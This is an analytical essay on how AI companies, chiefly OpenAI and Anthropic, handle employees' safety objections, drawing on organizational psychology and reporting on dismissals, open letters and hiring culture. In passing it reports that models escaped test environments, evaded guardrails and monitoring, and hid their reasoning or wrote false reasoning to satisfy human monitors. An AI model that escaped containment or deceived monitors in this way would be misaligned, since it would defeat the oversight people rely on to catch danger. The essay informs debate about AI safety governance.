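# Protecting dissent about safety inside mission-driven AI organizations

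## What safety dissent is and why AI companies depend on it

Safety dissent is an objection by someone inside an organization that a decision, product or practice is too dangerous, whether or not it breaks a rule. Examples include an engineer who argues against a launch and a researcher who argues that a new AI system should not be released. Spaceflight and aviation have decades of experience with such objections, and learned some of it from fatal accidents. Companies that build advanced AI are a newer case. They are also unusual, because two of the best known present themselves as safety projects as well as businesses.

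OpenAI and Anthropic are mission-driven organizations. They rely partly on a stated public purpose beyond profit to recruit staff, justify decisions and judge employees. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit committed to developing AI safely and in the public interest, according to the Axios article *OpenAI insiders' call*. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the company told staff that speaking up would help "advance our mission to build AGI that benefits all humanity". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do.) Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Both companies also have investors to satisfy. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious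 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk.

### Dissent, complaints, leaks and whistleblowing

A safety objection need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described insiders who want companies to stop training new models entirely. Training a model breaks no rule, but these insiders think it is too dangerous.

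OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes safety concerns from complaints about misconduct, which allege a breach. It defines misconduct as conduct that violates the law or company policy or endangers people in the workplace, so reporting a colleague for bypassing access controls would be a misconduct complaint. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The categories can overlap, since an intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies counts as misconduct. An investigator can usually settle a misconduct complaint by finding out what happened and comparing it with the rule, but a safety objection often depends on a forecast or on how much risk is acceptable, which facts about the past can't fully settle.

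A leak is an unauthorized disclosure, typically to the press, whatever the motive. The Information, a technology news site, relied on a leak for an article about supposed new model designs that people would find harder to monitor. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, denied being the source. They added that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. A leak about safety can therefore set back people arguing for safety inside a company.

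Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's employment agreements. They wrote that the agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

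People disagree about where leaking ends and whistleblowing begins. OpenAI classes media leaks as misconduct. Brian Martin, who studies the suppression of dissent, recommends anonymous whistleblowing, which he also calls "leaking in the public interest", because he says official protection often fails. The same person may also move through several of these categories. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try the official channel, and go to the press only when both have failed.

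### Exit, voice and loyalty

Discussions of these choices usually start with *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a book by the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1970) about decline in firms, organizations and states. Hirschman argued that when an organization is going wrong, a member can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change things by speaking up ("voice").

Exit and voice convey different information. In Lowenstein's (2025) restaurant example, a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked makes the fault plain, while one who never comes back leaves the owner guessing. Exit is forceful but gives up the chance to use voice later. Someone who stays can use voice again, though nobody is obliged to listen.

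Exit can also weaken voice among those who remain, and Hirschman observed that voice suffers badly when the first members to leave are the most valuable or care most about quality. AI safety staff fit this description fairly well. Researchers with rare skills can find other jobs quickly, and if the most worried people leave, they can no longer take part in internal arguments.

Loyalty, the third term, governs the balance between exit and voice. In a review of the book, Zhang describes it as an attachment that makes leaving harder. It can rest on a calculation that, over time, the organization will make more right turns than wrong ones. This gives voice more time to work. But Hirschman saw that attachment could also delay voice. Immigrants to the United States, he argued, had given up a lot to get in and so would be slow to admit any misgivings. At first they would assume the fault was their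 own. If the country's failings became too obvious to deny, they would then speak up with unusual force to make it live up to its image.

Hirschman was writing about a nation, which is much harder to leave than a company. Still, the analogy clearly fits the letter in which Korbak and colleagues called OpenAI's mission "central to our lives" and urged their former coworkers to keep holding the company to that mission.

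Besides voice and exit, a worried employee has a third option, silence, which means staying and saying nothing. To a manager, silence looks the same as agreement. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public about AI, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, yet "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign, so he used voice without exit. Even leaving does not always free a person to speak, since OpenAI at one time presented departing employees with non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticize the company.

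### What only insiders can see

People outside an AI company can't test a model that the company keeps to itself unless the company lets them, and any dangers it poses begin well before a customer uses it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system that it called "Model 2". Its staff were using it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

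Records of models' misbehavior are also largely internal. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around guardrails, escaped from sealed test environments or tried to evade monitoring, according to unnamed sources cited in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Many of these incidents were not public. Some of the testing was designed to provoke bad behavior, and most incidents had caused no known harm in the real world, but OpenAI was concerned enough to pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

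Companies publish some of this. Anthropic reported, for instance, that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task was impossible without escaping. An outsider can read that figure but cannot examine the individual runs or ask about the tests that Anthropic left out.

The same gap affects the companies' own rules. A safety framework is a company's published statement of which risks require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability and, if the ability reaches a set threshold, adds protections or holds the model back. OpenAI did this with its Astra model in 2026. It first slowed the release because it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities, then said that the model had reached that threshold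 and initially limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that August, which was that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Staff are well placed to know whether they and their colleagues follow those safeguards.

Transformer goes further and says whistleblowing is probably the only way the public can learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards. This is a little overstated, because companies publish test results and sometimes admit outside evaluators. But those evaluators see only what the company has agreed to show them, and an employee may know what else to ask for.

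Mills's November 2026 report on unreleased models showed how much can depend on insiders. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. The sources described arguments over whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

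OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed that the internal debate existed.

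The report is good evidence that serious worry exists inside both companies. It is weaker evidence of how common the worry is, since "many employees" is not a count and people who talk to reporters are unlikely to be a random sample. Readers also cannot check the claims about the models. Test records could partly show whether those claims are true, but the companies hold the records, and the public has only anonymous testimony.

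The law protects little of this dissent, because many of the feared harms are not illegal. Coxon feared that competition could push even a careful company to accept greater risks. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* noted that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety. An objection like his alleges no crime, so a statute that protects people who report crimes would not protect the person who raises it. A California law, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, protects some reports of catastrophic AI risk, but much dissent about legal conduct is still unprotected.

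### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had set out this problem two years earlier, in a June 4, 2024 open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

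Their argument was that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and had only weak duties to tell governments what they knew. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company itself. They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares that a person has already earned.
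2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding because someone has to decide when a process has "failed", and that might be the person with the grievance. The signatories partly addressed this problem by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first.

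OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it pointed to its anonymous hotline and new Safety and Security Committee. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the newsletter Platformer, criticized the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. That criticism is fair, although people who say their contracts forbid them to give details can hardly be expected to provide them. The lack of detail limits what anyone can conclude from the letter about OpenAI's conduct. It matters less to the four requests, which concern procedure and do not depend on any particular model having been dangerous.

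Collective statements have since become much larger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Employees take little risk when they agree with their chief scientist that the whole industry may need to slow down. They take more when they tell that scientist that next month's release is too dangerous, so the number of signatures doesn't prove that dissent had become easy.

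### Being heard and being right

Any of these people may be wrong. The insiders in Mills' November report disagreed. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, and no company could act on both views. Korbak and colleagues wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". That is plausible, but someone who sees a warning sign early may still misjudge how serious it is, for example because they don't know about a safeguard that another team has built.

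A company therefore has to be able to hear an objection, reject it and carry on. Executives also worry, reasonably in Transformer's view, that too broad a license to dissent would make their companies unmanageable or protect people who release trade secrets. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, according to the company's policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a reasonable principle, but employees can apply the test only if the company has shown its reasoning.

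Protecting dissent means that someone with the power to change the decision considers the objection on its merits and gives reasons for accepting or rejecting it. It also means that raising the objection does not harm the objector's job, pay, duties or standing.

The second condition is difficult to verify. Retaliation is adverse treatment of a person because that person raised a concern, so identifying it depends on knowing the reason for the treatment. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. To choose between such accounts, an outsider would need to know what each person did, what the rules were at the time, and how the company had treated others who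 did the same thing without raising objections.

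## How shared mission and urgency turn an objection into a question of fit

An objector can lose standing even when no one intends to punish them. Suppose a researcher asks for a two-week delay to investigate a strange test result. Colleagues first argue about the result. When they can't settle that, they argue about whether it matters enough to hold up a release, then about whether the researcher has good judgment, and a month later about whether the team can rely on this person. By then they are discussing the researcher's fit, meaning how well the person's values and way of working match the organization's, rather than the test. Most managers consider fit legitimate to assess.

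Psychologists have studied these steps separately, mostly with students or in ordinary firms. Nobody seems to have followed a single safety objection at an AI company through all of them. The full sequence is therefore a plausible inference from these findings, and some evidence counts against it.

### Hiring people who agree

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations grow homogeneous through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places whose goals resemble their own, the organization hires those it thinks will fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. This can happen without anyone enforcing conformity. Schneider thought the similarity was pleasant for members but dangerous in the long run, because people who see the world the same way may all miss the same change in it. Schneider and colleagues later compared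 personality tests from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization tended to resemble one another. This finding gives the theory only broad support here, because it concerns personality rather than opinions about AI risk.

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. When the founders left, OpenAI lost people inclined to object, and Anthropic started with a staff who already agreed on the main point. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism,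 a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

Anthropic also selects for shared values. All candidates go through a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another person wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had admitted this would make them unhappy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The Washington Post saw a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes the message in its extracts from the Post's article.

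Attraction is harder to observe, but one former employee has described it. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder in an informal chat in 2022 that governments would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that this was wrong, that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that "they trust me". Vendrov writes that this was, in retrospect, the moment of deciding to join. The co-founder had answered a disagreement with an appeal to trust, and Vendrov found that attractive. Vendrov cautions that these are one junior employee's memories, reconstructed years later and weighted towards emotional moments.

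An interview question about the stock going to zero seems to select for people who would stop work because of a danger. That should probably produce more safety dissent than hiring purely on skill and salary. But an interview about values can also select for agreement about who should handle the danger and how. An applicant might happily give up the stock for safety and still doubt that Anthropic should be training the most powerful models.

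The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* summarizes the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between innovators, who accept a group's goal but reject its way of getting there, and rebels, who reject both and propose new ones. Groups can value innovators, but they usually resent rebels. Most safety objectors at a mission-driven company start out as innovators, since they want the AI to be safe and think the current plan won't achieve it. Their objection becomes a question of fit when colleagues begin to treat them as rebels.

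### "If we slow down, a less careful rival wins"

People at an AI company with a safety mission can readily answer anyone who asks for more time. They can say that someone will build this technology whatever they do, and that every delay helps less careful competitors get ahead. If all of that is true, slowing down makes the world more dangerous.

Versions of this reasoning are common. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos and reported that staff treated certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. One former employee summed up the attitude as "it's responsible to acquire more power", because Anthropic would be the responsible one. Early in 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate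 safeguards, citing competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2026). On resigning from Anthropic, Coxon attacked the same reasoning in an appeal to people still at the labs, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" (Fortune, 2026).

The argument about rivals may well be correct. Its weakness is that it applies equally to every request for delay, whatever the reason for the request. A little algebra makes this plain. Let *q* be the amount by which fixing a problem lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and let *r* be the amount by which each week of delay raises that chance by helping less careful rivals. Waiting *w* weeks is worthwhile when

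*q* > *r* × *w*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fix removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe (*q*) and each week of delay adds a 1 in 10,000 chance (*r*). Delaying for less than ten weeks to make the fix then reduces the overall risk. The argument about rivals gives a reason to believe that *r* is greater than zero, but deciding whether to delay also requires an estimate of *q*, the risk the objector raised.

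When people skip that estimate, the dispute moves from evidence to priorities. The researcher with the strange test result has to defend going slowly in general. Anyone who keeps pressing the point seems to have forgotten the company's purpose, which is awkward for someone who joined because of it.

Companies sometimes delay training despite the argument about rivals, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. At Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its systems' safety. An employee can quote that promise to a manager, but it would protect dissent better if Anthropic had also said who decides when confidence is high enough.

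### From priorities to the person

Open disagreement is uncomfortable, and people look for ways to end the discomfort. *Cognitive dissonance in groups* (Matz and Wood, 2005) reports three experiments on this. Students who believed that the others in their group disagreed with them felt worse than students who believed the others agreed. They felt less discomfort when they had no choice about taking part or had a chance to affirm their own worth. They could also relieve it by persuading the others, changing their own minds, or moving to a group that shared their opinion. In a company, colleagues can try to persuade the objector or let the objector persuade them. If neither works, they may start to feel that the objector would be happier elsewhere.

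Stanley Schachter ran the classic experiment on how groups treat a member who won't give way, whom psychologists call a "deviate". For *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951), he invited students to join clubs. At each club's first meeting, eight to ten people spent 45 minutes discussing Johnny Rocco, a juvenile delinquent, and deciding whether he needed help or punishment. Three of them were actors. One always argued for the position the group most opposed, usually a long jail sentence, another agreed with the group throughout, and the third began by disagreeing and gradually came round.

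Schachter varied how cohesive the clubs were, by giving some of them members who were keen on the club's topic, and whether the case was relevant to the club's purpose. Afterwards the members nominated one another for committees and rated how much they wanted each person to stay.

Club members liked the actor who kept disagreeing the least, especially in the cohesive clubs. They nominated that actor for the lowly correspondence committee more often than chance would predict, and for the prestigious executive committee less often. They treated the actor who disagreed at first but later changed position as well as the one who had agreed all along, so the penalty was for continuing to disagree.

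Schachter also measured how much the members talked to each actor. He expected them to argue more and more with the dissenter and then give up, but this happened only in clubs that were both cohesive and working on a relevant task. In most of the others, members talked to the dissenter more and more until the end. A safety team with a strong shared purpose resembles the clubs that gave up, but only loosely, since Schachter's students were at their first meeting and had no careers at stake.

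The result has partly held up. Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, classes their results as mixed. Members again voted against the dissenter, but by a smaller margin. The pattern of conversation tended in the direction Schachter had reported, but the committee result did not recur. It is reasonable to believe that groups often like a persistent dissenter less, but not to assume that they always do or that the effect is large.

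A deadline makes groups harsher toward dissenters. In *Group Members' Reactions to Opinion Deviates and Conformists*, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts who had to agree on a site for their annual work camp. One member, secretly working with the experimenters, argued for either the popular site or an unpopular one, early in the discussion, midway through or near the end. The others rated the dissenter most harshly when the dissent came near the deadline, but timing made little difference to their ratings of a member who agreed with them. In two further experiments, the researchers used a noisy room instead of a deadline and again found that groups treated dissenters more harshly.

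The psychologists' explanation is that both conditions raise the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer instead of uncertainty. Fatigue and time pressure both raise it, according to *The Need for Closure*, a University of Maryland page on this research. In a later review, *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), Kruglanski and colleagues linked a high need for closure to pressure for uniform opinions, acceptance of autocratic leaders and rejection of members who deviate. Members also change what they say to a dissenter. *Conformity and Deviance* describes a common progression in which members first try to convince the dissenter, then ask the dissenter to go along so that everyone can finish, and finally talk among themselves as though the dissenter were not in the room.

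Safety evidence about an AI model tends to arrive late because nobody can test the final model until it is finished. The people who run the final tests will most often bring bad news near a deadline, so a company should expect them to become unpopular and make allowances when it judges their work. Late objections still sometimes deserve a cool reception, such as when someone who could have spoken in March waits until the day before a June launch and makes things harder for everyone else.

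At this stage colleagues may label the person who objects. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei criticizes "doomerism", by which he means a belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He was describing the public debate of 2023 and 2024, and he praised the many people who had thought about the risks soberly. The distinction is fair, but a chief executive's terms spread, and a manager can find it easier to decide that an alarmed colleague is a doomer than to work out whether the alarming claim is true. A manager who then doubts the colleague's judgment can easily start to wonder what that person might do with confidential information. That turns a disagreement about a model into a question of trust, and OpenAI gave "breach of trust" as its reason for dismissing Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

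### What everyone else learns

Colleagues who watch this happen draw conclusions about their own prospects. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed, but did not test, a theory of how silence can spread through a whole organization. In their account, top managers often dislike negative feedback, and many believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that unity is a sign of health. Such managers set up procedures that discourage employees from reporting bad news. Employees talk to one another and come to believe that speaking up is futile or dangerous. They may then say nothing even to a manager who would have listened.

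Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a troublemaker, and of harming valued relationships. Forty people are too few to estimate how common silence is across the economy, but their reasons are still informative, because a ban on formal retaliation does nothing about an employee's fear of becoming known as difficult.

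James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, identified five unspoken rules that people carry from job to job:

1. Don't criticize something the boss may have created or feel attached to.
2. Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
3. Don't go over the boss's head.
4. Don't embarrass the boss in public.
5. Expect speaking up to damage your career.

Four studies found that employees' beliefs about when to speak up helped explain their silence, even after accounting for their personalities and current managers. Employees may therefore stay silent for quite a while under a kind new manager. The rule that a concern needs solid data or a solution is especially unhelpful for safety, because a worried engineer may have only a pattern in a few test runs and no idea how to fix it. The rule against criticizing what the boss is attached to is a problem wherever the chief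 executive personally wrote the company's statement of its purpose.

Edmondson had earlier studied 51 teams at a manufacturer in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She found that teams inside one company can differ greatly in psychological safety, the shared belief that the team is a safe place to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. Teams with more of it did more to learn, including seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. The data are largely correlational, so success may also have made some teams feel safe. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion, because members of a close-knit team may be less willing to challenge one another.

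One visible ally can make it much easier to dissent. *Conformity and Deviance* recounts Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants had to match the length of a line after hearing a row of actors give an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in 32% of the trials where the actors were wrong, while people judging without that pressure erred less than 1% of the time. Conformity fell to 5.5% when one actor always answered correctly, but rose back to 28.5% when that ally began correctly and then joined the majority. Errors rose less when the ally left the room instead. An objector who recants under pressure may therefore discourage colleagues more than one who resigns, though judging lines is very different from judging a model release.

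Some people in and around AI companies seem to have such fears. The Post's sources spoke anonymously to avoid retaliation from Anthropic, and Axios's applicant did so for fear of losing future job opportunities. When OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, objected publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Achiam saw this risk even with a job title that referred to the company's mission. These remarks are evidence that people feared consequences, but they don't establish that the companies would have imposed them. Some staff also have a financial reason to keep quiet, because much of their wealth is in company shares.

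### When commitment helps the dissenter

Experiments suggest that shared purpose does not simply suppress dissent, and that a group's most devoted members are often not the quietest. In *Avoiding Groupthink*, Dominic Packer (2009) found that students who identified strongly with their university were more willing than weakly attached students to disagree openly about problems that affected the whole community. Packer's explanation is that dissent takes effort and makes people less popular, and they accept this for a group they care about when they think it is harming itself. On other matters, they may conform more than anyone. Coxon, Hubinger and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed all fit this description reasonably well. However, Packer's students were only stating their willingness to speak, which is easier than speaking, and they had no salary to lose.

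Groups also tend to take criticism better from their own members. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed this in *"It's OK If We Say It, But You Can't"* (2002) and later experiments. Australians who read identical criticisms of Australia, for example, reacted less defensively when they thought an Australian had written them. They assumed a fellow Australian meant to be constructive but were less sure about a foreigner. In a 2004 experiment, though, Hornsey and colleagues found that insiders lost much of this advantage if they did not seem attached to the group.

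A committed insider can make hard criticisms because colleagues believe the insider wants the organization to succeed. Questioning the insider's fit casts doubt on that commitment, and colleagues then hear the same criticism as an attack. Doubts about loyalty therefore damage an objector more than doubts about, say, statistical skill, because a better statistician could rerun the analysis, but colleagues have no comparable way to check a motive.

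The advantage of being an insider also has exceptions. Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016), in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, cite an earlier study in which MBA students took dissent better from a medical student than from another MBA student. People may expect those who resemble them to agree, and be more annoyed when they don't. The paper also cites findings, some of them Hornsey's, that groups judge an internal critic less harshly when the criticism is private. Its own five experiments concerned online discussions. Majorities paid more attention to new information from a minority when members could also message one another secretly, apparently because the majorities felt less in control of the conversation. Groups with that option also made better decisions. A private conversation is therefore a sensible place to start, but colleagues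 never see the objection answered and may conclude that nobody raised it.

The best-known theory in this area, groupthink, has weaker support than its fame suggests. In *Victims of Groupthink*, Irving Janis (1972) studied disasters such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that close-knit groups under stress come to value agreement more than a realistic look at the alternatives. Members censor themselves, pressure doubters and mistake silence for consent. The theory's close resemblance to the process described above is a reason to be careful, because Janis chose cases he knew had ended badly and then looked for the symptoms, which makes confirmation easy.

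Research has given little support to Janis's central claim that cohesion leads to groupthink. When Matie Flowers tested it in 1977, groups with a domineering leader considered fewer facts and solutions, but it made no difference whether the members already knew one another. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters score historical accounts of government decisions. Faulty procedures, such as a leader who pushes for one answer, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and outside threat did not. James Esser's 1998 review of 25 years of research also found little consistent support for the role Janis gave to cohesion. If these results are right, a company would do better to change how meetings run and who speaks first than to try to make its staff care less about the mission.

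### What is documented at AI companies

Much of the published reporting concerns Anthropic, partly because of its stock market listing in November 2026. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo writes that the company's staff are perhaps the most ideologically devoted at any AI developer, and that some researchers call them "cultish". Amodei gives regular company-wide talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", and also leads through essays and long internal memos.

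However, in a Fortune report published nine days after the listing, three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Some people were asking whether that culture could survive in a public company, or whether Anthropic had already betrayed its founding principles. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "We remain true to our vision," and said the company wanted to show that an AI developer could be both careful and commercially successful, and to get companies to compete on safety.

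Schneider's theory gives reason to expect this kind of trouble, since a company attracts people for new reasons as it becomes rich and famous. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Axios. He also asks new recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. The effect on dissent is hard to predict. A larger and more mixed staff should contain more opinions, but an early employee who once spoke for nearly everyone may now look like a member of a faction.

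Nolan also describes a break between Anthropic and parts of the AI safety movement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An employee who agrees with outside critics now risks seeming to side with opponents, whereas before the break those critics were allies. This is an inference from the research on insiders and outsiders, and confirming it would take evidence from inside Anthropic.

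Amodei gives a more favorable account. According to Fortune, he said on a podcast that he is "unfiltered" with staff, acknowledges problems and avoids corporate language, and that he can do this because "we try to hire people that we trust". Candor from leaders helps, since employees can't challenge reasoning they have never heard. But it doesn't mean employees can be candid in return, and a leader who is frank because he trusts his staff gives them a reason to protect that trust. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), an outside commentator who often criticizes the company, calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

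On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that they could not work with people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also complained that the directors had told company leaders that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Both sides appealed to the same mission, and the letter quickly moved from criticizing the directors' actions to criticizing the directors themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed it. Altman returned within the week.

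Accounts differ on how freely people signed. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that senior staff had called colleagues late at night to urge them to sign, and that some employees felt pressured. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, was defending that decision when she said in a 2024 podcast interview that employees had heard only two options, his immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, answered that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, and that an outside review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety.

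The 95% figure doesn't show whether employees signed out of sincere support or fear of being one of the few missing names, since either would produce a nearly unanimous public letter. Employees also had ordinary reasons to sign, including a planned sale of their shares that the crisis had put at risk. A secret ballot would have been more informative. The episode is also only indirect evidence about how OpenAI's staff would treat a colleague who objected to a model, because the dispute was about a chief executive's candor.

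Hiring for shared values at AI companies is well documented, as is the argument about rivals, and several people have said they feared consequences. Public accounts rarely describe the step in between, when a manager who has failed to answer a technical objection begins to write about the objector's judgment. Evidence of that would appear in performance reviews and private messages, which companies keep confidential, often for good reasons.

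### Telling a performance problem from a relabelled objection

Some objectors are bad at their jobs, and an employee who expects a poor review may raise a safety concern as cover. A board member or investigator who can see the records needs a way to tell these cases from those in which a safety objection was relabelled as poor fit.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a manager recorded missed deadlines in January and the employee first objected in April, the objection did not cause the complaint. If the complaint first appears a week after the objection, suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't proof, because the pressure before a launch produces both objections and real mistakes. The investigator should look for the first written record of both the objection and the complaint, since people don't reliably remember when they began to doubt a colleague.

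Earlier reviews help show whether an employee's behavior changed or only the description of it. A researcher praised as "rigorous" in one review and faulted as "rigid" in the next may not have changed their behavior. The later reviewer should be able to point to something new that the researcher did. Words such as "judgment", "alignment" and "trust" need particular care, because a manager can apply them without naming any incident. Sometimes there is an incident, but it results from how people received the objection, as when an employee whom managers have ignored for months loses their temper in a meeting. The investigator should then ask about those months as well as the outburst.

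If the company disciplines someone for sharing a document too widely, it should also be able to show how it treated others who shared similar documents but raised no objections. For a complaint about tone, the best comparison is a colleague who argued just as bluntly for launching sooner. A small team may have few comparable cases, and no two are identical, so an investigator may have to look across several departments.

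Finally, somebody should check whether anyone answered the objection. Whoever answers should address the evidence, give reasons and name who made the decision. The answer should make just as much sense to a reader who doesn't know who raised the concern. "We reran the test 500 times and the result did not recur" meets that standard, but "She has never really believed in what we are doing here" does not. A missing answer doesn't rule out a real performance problem, because an unreliable researcher can still be right about a test. If the company dismisses that researcher for good reasons, it should still assign someone else to explain the strange test result before the release.

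## NASA before and after the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. Before both accidents, engineers had worried about the part that later failed. Official investigators reconstructed in detail what happened to those worries. Nobody outside an AI company can yet do the same for a disputed model release. NASA then changed how it handles technical dissent, and a troubled flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested those changes in 2024.

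### The night before Challenger's launch

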